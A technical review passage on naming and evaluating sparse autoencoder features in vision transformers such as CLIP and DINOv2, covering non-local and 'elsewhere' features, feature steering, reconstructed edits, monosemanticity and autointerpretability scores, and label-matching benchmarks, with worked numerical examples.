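Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer's SAE by hand to estimate how often a feature's heat map fails to show what makes it fire. They counted a feature as non-local if its most active patches did not match its effective receptive field. Non-local features were scarce before layer 9, and the few found there fired only on the class token. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The non-local features included "knight in armour" and "three".

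With 100 features, the 95% interval around 14% runs from about 9% to 22%. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgements are subjective. The first 100 features may be unrepresentative too. In a Matryoshka SAE, the kind they used, the lowest-numbered features usually belong to the smallest nested dictionary, which has to reconstruct the vectors on its own. These features tend to be broad, so a random 100 might well contain fewer non-local ones.

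Ro and colleagues measure something related for the whole dictionary, without anyone judging pictures. Their test uses the two crops described earlier, which are shifted by one patch. For each feature they take the five images that activate it most, make both crops of each, and compare where the feature fires within the shared area. The contextual dependency score (CDS) of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big),$$

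where the two $M$ terms are the feature's activation maps on the two crops, scaled so that each sums to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least distance that the activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid.

For a grid of 13 by 13 patches, $D$ is about 18.4. A feature that fires on a bus's front wheel in both crops scores 0. If it instead fires on a patch three rows down and four columns across in the other crop, it has moved a distance of 5 and scores 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues classify a feature as global in scope if its score is above 0.14, a cut-off they placed between the peaks in the distribution of scores.

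By this measure, 29% of the features are global in ViT-B/16, 15% in ViT-L/14 and 32% in a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The 15% does not confirm Han and colleagues' 14%, because a feature could fire steadily on the same patch of floor in both crops and still depend on pills somewhere else.

Global features fire mostly on the few tokens with unusually large values. In ViT-B/16, their average activation was 83 on those tokens and under 2 on the others. Removing the global features from the patch vectors barely changed the score of a classifier that labels each part of a scene (from 25.9 to 26.0), whereas removing the local features cut it to 11.7. Ro and colleagues found a similar division in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained with class labels.

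A feature that draws on the whole picture could represent an abstract concept such as "three" or "despair", but it could also represent a mixture that nobody can name. Han and colleagues describe their non-local features as highly abstract. In Ro and colleagues' examples, however, the top images of local features usually share a clear subject, while those of global features are often only loosely related or have no obvious connection.

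### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

In DINOv2, a feature can fire entirely outside the part of the image that causes it to fire. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the model and identified which features mattered most to a linear classifier for each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included an "elsewhere" feature, which fires across the background but not on the animal.

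Its heat map looks like that of a background detector. But when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the picture, the feature went silent as well. They confirmed the dependence by hiding random parts of each picture and measuring the activation, using 8,000 masked versions per explanation. The importance of patch $i$ is the average activation over the masks that leave it visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1 \,\big].$$

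Here $m$ is the mask and $f$ is the feature's activation. If the average were 6 for masks that show the rabbit's face and 2 for masks that show a given patch of grass, the face would matter more. In their examples, the animal was consistently the most important region, although the feature doesn't fire there.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation, "not the object, but the object exists". They also mention a simpler possibility, that DINOv2 spreads evidence about the animal over the surrounding patches. The feature might then be inactive on the animal because the SAE allows an average of only eight active features per token, and on a patch of fur eight others may be stronger. A result from Gu and colleagues fits this simpler account slightly better. They found what they take to be an elsewhere feature in DINOv3, and it was still active on the birds in their pictures, but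 more weakly than on the background.

"Meadow" would be a bad name for a feature that fires only on the grass around a rabbit. The name would seem to fit every photograph of a rabbit in a meadow, but the feature wouldn't fire on an empty meadow. Comparing pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, here the presence of the rabbit, would reveal the mistake.

### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

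As well as hiding parts of the picture, a researcher can change the feature itself and see what the model does differently. The simplest way would be to set the feature's activation to a new value, decode the SAE's activations, and pass the result to the rest of the model. But that would also replace the original vector with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so any change in the output might come from the reconstruction error.

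Stevens and colleagues avoid this by calculating the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and adding it back after the edit. If $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction with the new activations $f'$, then

$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(f' - f).$$

When only feature $j$ changes, this reduces to

$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's direction. Everything else in the vector stays as it was, including whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

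In the small dictionary from the start of this report, feature A had a direction of (0.8, 0, 0.6) and an activation of 4.5 on the vector (5, 3, 3). Removing the feature gives (5, 3, 3) − 4.5 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.4, 3, 0.3). Decoding without the correction would have given (1, 2.5, 0), which also changes the middle number, even though feature A's direction is 0 there.

### Blue feathers and sand

In their best-known demonstration, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to recognise 200 bird species, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. They gave it a photograph of a blue jay, selected the wing, and found a feature whose top examples suggested blue feathers. When they suppressed the feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

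Three more examples in the appendix follow the same pattern.

| Bird in the photograph | Feature suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars and no red |

These changes are persuasive because they are specific. Subtracting a large arbitrary vector could easily change a prediction, but would be unlikely to change it to a similar bird that lacks exactly the suppressed marking four times in a row. Still, Stevens and colleagues chose the examples and do not report how often suppression has the expected effect. Suppressing random features of the same strength, as the PatchSAE study did in its classification tests, would give a baseline.

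The second demonstration uses DINOv2 and a classifier that labels every patch of a scene. Stevens and colleagues found a sand feature and suppressed it in all patches of a beach picture, including those without sand. The classifier then labelled the sand patches "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels of the other patches hardly changed. When they suppressed a bed feature in the same way, the classifier labelled the bedspread "table" and the pillows "pillow".

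These experiments are good evidence that the classifiers used the features, but weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. In a set of bird photographs, a feature for blue feathers and a feature for anything blue would have the same effect on the blue jay. Testing whether the feature fires on blue cars would help tell them apart. The sand feature might likewise represent sand, beaches or pale, grainy surfaces.

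In one of the appendix's pictures, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "car" feature, and a van on the right of the street disappeared from the labels too. If the feature was active on the van, "car" is too narrow a name. But the change could also have reached the van's patches from nearby cars, since the edited vectors pass through one more layer of attention before the classifier. Checking the feature's activation on the van would help distinguish these explanations.

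*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports a broader match between what activates a feature and what the feature does. The project trained an SAE on 1.4 million image embeddings, found that about 58,000 of the SAE's 163,000 features were ever active, and built a tool for previewing the effect of changing one. It reports that "many" features had an explanation that fitted both their activations and their effects. This is encouraging, but it leaves open how many had a different explanation for each.

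### Turning the edited vectors into a picture

If editing a feature changes the model's prediction, the feature matters for some class, but we can still only guess which visual property is responsible. Gu and colleagues' method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), shows the effect of the edit as a picture by decoding the edited vectors with a separate network trained to turn patch vectors back into images.

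Their edit is the same as the one above, written with a scale factor $\gamma$:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k.$$

Here $h_p$ is the vector of patch $p$ and $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on that patch. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, $\gamma = 1$ leaves it unchanged and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. To avoid disturbing the whole image, Gu and colleagues edit only the smallest group of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited vectors then pass through the backbone's final layer and the decoder.

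In one example, the photographs that activate a feature most strongly show birds with pale tails, and those that activate it weakly do not. The feature could represent the tail's colour, its pose or prominence, or the fact that the bird is flying. When Gu and colleagues turned the feature up, the tail became brighter and whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* avoids the problem of co-occurring properties differently, by using a blank white image, which has no tail or pose to confuse the explanation. However, a language model then has to put the result into words, whereas RecSAEI lets a person compare two pictures.

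### Does seeing the change help?

Gu and colleagues tested whether their reconstructions help predict a feature's behaviour. They trained a separate SAE for each pairing of two vision models (DINOv3 and SigLIP 2) with four image datasets, which were two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. From each of the eight SAEs they drew 1,000 random features that met their criteria, and they found five pairs of held-out images for each feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, received some form of explanation and had to choose which image in each pair activated the feature more, a task where guessing would score 50%.

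The two images in each pair had to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one had to be less than 15% of its activation on the other. A model that only recognised the general subject would therefore do little better than chance.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the eight combinations. "Low" means images with low activations, and "edits" means reconstructions with the feature turned down and up.

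| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | CUB, DINOv3 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and edits | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top and low examples and edits | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

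On NABirds with DINOv3, adding low-activation images to the top examples raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and then adding the edited reconstructions raised it by another 1.8. The larger gain came from ordinary photographs that are very easy to find, which is another reason to look beyond the strongest activations when naming a feature.

The edits gave higher accuracy than top and low examples in seven of the eight combinations. With 5,000 pairs each, a gain of 1.8 points is probably real, but the 0.4 points for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet could easily be chance. On ImageNet with DINOv3, the edits lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%, and from 74.7% to 71.4% when GPT-5.6-Terra had only the top examples. The larger drop is unlikely to be noise. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's coarser categories make the task easier even without the edits, which would explain a small gain but not a loss.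 Some of the reconstructions may have been misleading.

A follow-up on 200 NABirds features gave more discouraging results for naming features. GPT-5.6-Terra first wrote a one-sentence description from the evidence, then made its predictions from that sentence alone. Descriptions based on top and low examples gave 67.3% accuracy, and those that also drew on the edits gave 67.1%. When the model saw the images themselves, the edits raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The short descriptions therefore failed to capture the extra information in the edits.

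The benchmark also leaves out the features that matter most for abstraction. Gu and colleagues excluded features that fire too often. Their paper gives the limit as 0.1% of images in one place and as an activation frequency of 1% in another, and either would probably rule out a general dog feature on ImageNet. The test images also come from the same collection as the SAE's training images, so a high score shows that an explanation works on new photographs of birds, for example, but doesn't show whether it works on drawings of birds or toy birds.

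### When the edit and the feature disagree

If an edited image shows more of a feature, running it through the backbone and the SAE again should give a higher activation. Gu and colleagues checked this for edits meant to strengthen or weaken a feature. For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

They attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAE and the decoder. A researcher who uses such pictures to name a feature should therefore run each one back through the model and discard those that fail.

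Class-token features did better, at 87.0%. The decoder cannot take the class token as input, so Gu and colleagues change these features indirectly. They use gradients to find which patch features active in the picture most influence the chosen class-token feature, then combine the directions of those patch features. In one comparison on NABirds, combining 256 patch features raised the class-token feature by 99.8 inside the model, and 33.9 of that increase remained after decoding and re-encoding the picture. Following the raw gradient instead raised the feature by 342.5 inside the model, but the change after decoding and re-encoding was −18.5. A vector that corresponds to no sensible picture can evidently produce a very large internal response.

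For all three class-token features broken down in detail, the most influential patch feature was the "elsewhere" one. So a class-token feature that seems to represent the colour of a bird's neck may depend partly on background patches that register a bird's presence.

### What an edit leaves open about scope

Which images make a feature fire depends on its encoder row and offset, but what an edit changes depends on its decoder direction. Two features with different encoder rows could share the same decoder direction. Adding the same amount of either would then produce the same whiter tail, even if one fired only on birds and the other also fired on snow.

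Scaling a feature also does nothing where the feature is silent, because $(\gamma - 1) \times 0 = 0$. If a school bus feature misses half of all line drawings of school buses, RecSAEI leaves those drawings unchanged and so cannot show why the feature missed them. Adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction would change them, but this would show the direction's effect on a drawing, not why the encoder failed to respond to it.

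Editing an image can narrow down which names for a feature are worth testing. The white-tail feature could be tested on pictures of perched birds with white tails and flying birds with dark ones. If it fires only on the perched birds, the colour explanation has passed a test it could have failed. A picture of a white-tailed deer would then show whether "bird" belongs in the name, which editing photographs of birds could not settle.

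## Scoring how well a named concept fits a feature

Researchers can score every feature in the dictionary automatically instead of checking names by hand. Some scores measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Others measure how well a written description predicts the feature's activations, or how closely those activations match human labels for the images.

A good score would be low when the named concept doesn't fit the feature, and would also show whether the feature is broader or narrower than the concept.

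### How alike the images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which doesn't require a name at all. A separate network, the image encoder, turns every image in a test set into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The feature's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

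$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Pach and colleagues use DINOv2's Base model as the encoder and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the test set.

In an invented example, a school bus feature fires at 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of buses, and at 0.5 on a drawing of a bus.

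| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 and photograph 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Photograph 1 and drawing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Photograph 2 and drawing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.82 |

The score is 0.82 / 1.7 = 0.48. If the feature had not activated on the drawing, only the first pair would count and the score would be 0.8, so generalising to drawings lowers the feature's score.

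The feature would also score 0.48 if the third picture were a brick chimney that looked equally unlike the buses. A low MS can therefore mean either that a feature is polysemantic or that it represents one concept with many appearances. For example, the CLIP feature for Brazil fires on a skyline, a flag and a pavement. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it is unlikely to give those three similar vectors. Label entropy is ambiguous in the same way.

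MS takes weak activations into account. Suppose a feature fires at 1 on 16 images and at 0.1 on 1,000 others. Each pair of weak images has a weight of only 0.01, but there are 499,500 such pairs, and they make up about three quarters of the total weight. If the weak images were a random mixture, the score would be low even if the top 16 images all showed the same concept.

### The highest scores and what people think of them

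In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on class tokens from several layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. The table shows their results for Matryoshka SAEs on the model's final output, including averages from the paper's appendix. "×4" means the dictionary has four times as many features as the input vector has dimensions.

| | Original neurons | ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
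|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest MS | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average MS | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The SAE's features score much higher than the original neurons, even when there are as many features as neurons. But we can learn little from a neuron's score about the images that activate it most. A neuron's value varies above and below zero across all images, so rescaling gives nearly every image a substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity between any two ImageNet photographs, which would explain why the neurons' scores hardly differ.

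The top score of 1.00 does not necessarily indicate a good feature either, because a feature reaches it only when its images have almost identical DINOv2 vectors. In a very large dictionary, such a feature may well fire on just one pair of near-duplicate photographs, which would make it a memorised example rather than a concept.

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features side by side and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected answers from 71 people, with three answers for each of 1,000 pairs. The majority chose the feature with the higher MS in 82.8% of pairs. That share was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

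The overall figure depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, which they spread roughly evenly over the possible differences in score. Two features picked at random from a dictionary with an average MS of 0.2 would usually have closer scores, so agreement would be lower. The study also supports MS only as a measure of how similar the top images look. Participants did not have to name a feature or judge the images on which it fired weakly. The question also favoured sets that look alike, so people might well have chosen the koalas over a set showing a skyline, a flag and a pavement.

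The scores also depend heavily on the encoder. The original neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 but 0.48 with CLIP's Base model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute this to how widely each encoder spreads its vectors. In their tests, the average similarity of two images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for a version of DINOv3, and features scored higher with CLIP. An MS of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another. The encoder seems to affect the ranking of features less, since people agreed with MS about equally often for both of Pach and colleagues' encoders.

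Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder and treats two images as similar if they activate many of the same SAE features. For example, if each image activates ten features and they share four, the similarity is 4/16 = 0.25. In one comparison, MS ranked a feature for animals, textures, boats and food above one for islands and musical instruments, while the new score reversed the order. This is probably an improvement, but the Rio skyline and the Brazilian flag are unlikely to share many other features, so the Brazil feature could do badly on this score too.

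A feature that is narrower than its name can do very well on both scores. One that fires only on school buses photographed from the front would probably have a higher MS than one that fires on all school buses.

### Predicting activations from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues test a description directly with their autointerpretability score, which they adapted from work on language models. In their naming procedure, a language model describes a feature from five images that strongly activate it. To compute the score, the model then predicts the feature's activations on five other such images and five random ones. It works from captions that LLaVA 1.5 writes for each square of a 4 × 4 grid over the image. The score is the correlation between the squares' predicted and actual activations, which are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

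A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

One published example is a feature described as responding to "green vegetation", which scored 0.76. The evidence for the description included a square captioned as blue sky with white clouds, which had an activation of 6, the same as a square showing a leaf. The feature may therefore respond to natural backgrounds in general, in which case the name is too narrow despite its high score. The model also predicted 8 or 9 for several squares whose actual activation was 5. Such errors lower the score little because a correlation ignores differences in overall scale.

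A more serious problem is that the test images usually leave out activations between the strongest and zero. If a feature fires on 1% of images, there is a 95% chance that it fires on none of the five random ones. Suppose a feature for large yellow vehicles has school buses as its ten strongest images. The name "school bus" would correctly predict high activations on the strong images and none on the random ones, but the test would leave out diggers, which activate the feature moderately.

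The test is no better at finding features that are narrower than their names. To show that a "school bus" feature is too narrow, it would need images of school buses that don't activate the feature. If one image in 1,000 shows a school bus, five random images have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

The gap in the middle of the activation range is probably smaller in Chiaburu and colleagues' experiments, because their SAEs are unusually dense, with about half of the 12,288 features active on an average patch in the standard version. They also tested only the 200 features with the highest average activation in each SAE, so their random images must often have included moderate activations. The same test on a typical SAE with about 30 active features would cover much less of the range.

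Drawing the test images from every part of the activation range and adding near misses would solve most of these problems. The benchmark that Gu and colleagues built for their edited pictures partly does this by pairing similar images that have very different activations.

### A small user study and a wide range of scores

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do the same task as the language model. The participants saw five strongly activating images for each of two features, described the concept, and predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 2 for ten more images. The features represented branches and water in photographs of birds. After the researchers removed vague answers, 16 participants remained.

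For the 14 images on which a correlation could be calculated, the model's scores and the participants' average scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anything from weak to very close. The model did better than the average participant on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Both concepts are easy to see in a single square, so the study provides no evidence about features such as "Brazil" or "crash".

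The main experiment covered 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three backbones and three datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores for each type. The matching pursuit SAE chooses its features one at a time, in 100 steps.

| SAE type | Features active on a patch | Autointerpretability score | MS as calculated by Chiaburu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | about 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
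| TopK | about 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

Low scores don't necessarily mean the features are hard to interpret. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, the captions may leave out what a feature responds to, or the language model may reason badly from them.

They also found that the best of the 27 SAEs usually differs from one common metric to another. They compared reconstruction quality, sparsity, MS, the autointerpretability score and three measures of how the dictionary is organised. Only three pairs of metrics had correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and none included MS or the autointerpretability score.

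Part of the disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated MS. The formula in their appendix divides by the number of image pairs, whereas Pach and colleagues divide by the total weight. In the school bus example, suppose the test set had 1,000 images and the feature did not fire on the other 997. Pach and colleagues' formula would still give 0.48, but dividing by all 499,500 pairs would give 0.0000016. Dividing by the number of pairs gives higher scores mainly to features that fire often, which fits the table, where MS falls as the SAEs get sparser. So we also cannot compare these values with the range of 0.1 to 0.6 that Chiaburu and colleagues quote from the original study. Their broader warning against relying on a single metric still seems right, but the evidence that MS disagrees with the autointerpretability score is weaker than it looks.

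### When one concept has several features

Human labels provide a more direct test because they identify which images fit a name and which do not. But feature splitting or absorption may cause a single feature to match a label badly even when the dictionary represents the concept well.

Splitting replaces one feature with several more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a language model feature for punctuation that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In the simplest model, described in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the new features all keep the old one's direction, and each fires on its own share of the inputs. A bus feature might split into one for buses seen from the front and one for buses seen from the side.

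Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns one feature for India and another for Asia except India.

The training loss encourages absorption. Suppose the backbone represents "bus" and "double-decker" by perpendicular directions $g$ and $s$, each of length 1, and a picture of a double-decker contains $g + s$. An SAE with separate features for the two needs an activation of 1 for each, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature with direction $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to about 1.41. The general bus feature can then stay inactive on double-deckers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a proof of this effect for a similar case.

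The review also reports absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in language models, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates come from tests of whether a feature detects the first letter of a word. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same kind of task to test for splitting, and counts a concept as split if adding more features to the best one raises F1 by more than 0.03. A similar test for a ViT would need equally reliable labels, which are harder to get because whether something is a bus is less clear-cut than whether a word starts with S.

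### Matching features to labels

Klotz and colleagues allow for both problems by matching each label to a small set of features. They first record only whether each image has the label and whether each feature fires on it. In the example below, the first four of the eight images show a bus.

| | Images 1 to 8 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "bus" | 11110000 | | | |
| Feature A | 11000000 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
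| Feature B | 00110001 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 11110001 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |

Here F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Feature A fires only on images with buses but misses half of them, so "bus" is too broad a name for it. Feature B also misses half the bus images and fires on one image without a bus. Together, the two features fire on every bus image and one image without a bus.

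The method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds such sets one feature at a time. It starts with the best match for the label, which is A. It then removes the images that A covers, leaving 00110000, and looks for the best match for the rest. B matches this remainder with an F1 of 0.8. The search stops when another feature would no longer improve the F1 of the whole set, or when the set reaches a limit, usually three. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each feature by a version of F1 that favours precision, since other features can make up for low recall. (Their formula for the final score has "and" where the procedure has "or". With "and", features A and B would score 0, because they never fire on the same image.)

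They applied the method to SAEs trained on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and COCO images of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Sets of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than single features. Splitting and absorption would produce this result, although adding features can also improve a match by chance.

Low precision suggests that a feature is broader than its name, and low recall suggests that it is narrower. For example, Klotz and colleagues looked at the top four images for the features matched to "orange upperparts". Three of the birds lacked the label because their orange feathers were on the underside, so "orange plumage" would be a better name.

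The labels can also be wrong or too limited. For "striped breast", one of the top four birds had clear stripes but lacked the label, so a correct activation counted as an error. Neither dataset has a label for Brazil, so a perfect Brazil feature would have nothing to match. A poor match with every available label is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no meaning.

### Changing one attribute

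A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, so Klotz and colleagues also test the matched sets on their pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They use 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which one attribute is replaced with another, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, in which an object is removed.

Each label's set of features counts as active if any feature in it fires. Let $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ be the average change for the attribute that appears and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ the average change for the one that disappears. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

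$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 pairs change a solid belly to a striped one. The features for "striped" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is 0.55. The features for "solid" switch off in 40 pairs and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.85 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

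A feature for the branch that the bird sits on would score about 0, but a feature for stripes of any kind could get the top score, because it would switch on when the belly became striped and the test has no pictures of zebras or deckchairs. A feature for large yellow vehicles would likewise switch off when a school bus was removed from a picture of a street. The test can therefore show that a feature follows something other than the attribute, or responds to it only some of the time, but not that the feature also responds to other things.

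The pairs are also imperfect. An automatic classifier accepted 2,504 of the edited scenes, but people then rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still visible. Klotz and colleagues kept only the approved scenes, but they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs they did not check by hand may contain errors.

Klotz and colleagues also measured how often the features for other attributes changed when they should have stayed the same, which was in about 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. The rate for the birds is high for a test meant to isolate a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider both rates low. Some of the changes may come from the image editor rather than the features.

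### Comparing with an untrained autoencoder

A score that is as high for an SAE with random weights as for a trained one cannot be measuring what the trained SAE has learned. Klotz and colleagues therefore calculated several scores for their trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and completely random activations.

| Score | Trained SAEs compared with the two controls |
|---|---|
| Label matching | clearly higher |
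| TAPAScore | clearly higher, with both controls near zero |
| MS | little difference |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor of labels from features | higher on COCO, little difference on the birds |
| CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours | higher than random activations, but lower than the untrained SAE |

The result for MS seems to conflict with the large gap that Pach and colleagues found between SAE features and the original neurons, but their comparison did not include an untrained SAE. An untrained feature is a random direction, and images with a large component along the same direction in CLIP's space may already look somewhat alike. Some of the gap may therefore come from looking at a few strongly activating images rather than from training.

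This comparison is a slightly unfair test of MS, which Pach and colleagues designed for individual features. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over each dictionary, which could hide some excellent features among many poor ones. Comparing the best 100 features of a trained SAE with the best 100 of an untrained one would be informative.

Label matching also needs this control because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance. For untrained SAEs, the matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline when they compare dictionaries of different sizes. In one test on COCO with CLIP, sets of up to ten features from a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.34 above the baseline with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048. When they instead took the ten features with the highest individual F1 scores, the sets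 scored 0.08 and 0.16 above the baseline, because most of those features repeated one another or added errors.

### The effect of dictionary size

Larger dictionaries often match labels better but respond less reliably when an attribute changes. The table shows the pattern for SAEs trained on CLIP.

| SAE type | Birds, matching above baseline | Birds, TAPAScore | Everyday scenes, TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
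| BatchTopK | best at 512 features | similar pattern to matching | rises to roughly 512–1,024, then falls |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | similar pattern to matching | best at 2,048, then levels off |
| TopK | best at 2,048 | best at a small size, then falls sharply | rises to roughly 512–1,024, then falls |
| JumpReLU | rises from 256 to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

The conflict is clearest in the TopK results for birds. As the dictionary grows, its features match the labels in existing photographs better but detect the same attributes less well in edited ones. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best. The decline was usually milder with DINOv2, and the TAPAScore for Matryoshka SAEs on birds kept rising up to the largest dictionary size.

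Splitting is one possible explanation. If a large dictionary has ten features for different kinds of striped belly, a set of three will miss many of the edited birds. Overfitting is another. The bird dataset has about 6,000 training photographs, and these SAEs are trained on one vector per photograph, so a dictionary of 4,096 features has about two for every three photographs.

These results do not establish a best size for an SAE trained on ImageNet, which has over 200 times as many photographs as the bird dataset. PatchSAE's dictionary is 12 times as large as the largest one here. Still, two other studies also found lower scores at larger sizes. Average MS fell when Pach and colleagues' dictionaries grew beyond about ×4, and Tian and colleagues found lower recall in larger SAEs for language models.

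Dictionary size also affects how a researcher should read a feature's name. In a dictionary of 256 features, one called "horse" may have to cover similar animals as well. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples at that size, the feature that best matched "horse" had a dog among its top four images. The problem remained in a dictionary of 2,048 features, where the top four images included a dog and a bench.

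### Labels for every patch

Testing whether a feature fires on the right part of a picture requires labels for parts of images. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people outlined objects and surfaces from 150 classes. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations for patches of ImageNet images, without labels. For each class, they used ADE20K's training images to choose the one feature that best predicted which patches belonged to the class, then tested that feature on the validation images.

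Two older methods serve as baselines for the SAEs. K-means sorts patches into 16,384 groups, and PCA finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. In the table, "purity" is the share of the 16 most active patches that belong to the class. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all patches.

| Method | Purity of the top 16 patches | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 |
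|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.80 | 0.03 | 3% |
| PCA | 0.61 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Standard SAE | 0.75 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.81 | 0.32 | 45% |

K-means and the Matryoshka SAE have almost the same purity, but the SAE's average precision is ten times as high. There are so many k-means groups that each probably contains only a small part of its class, an extreme form of splitting. Someone looking at the top 16 patches would see little difference between the two methods.

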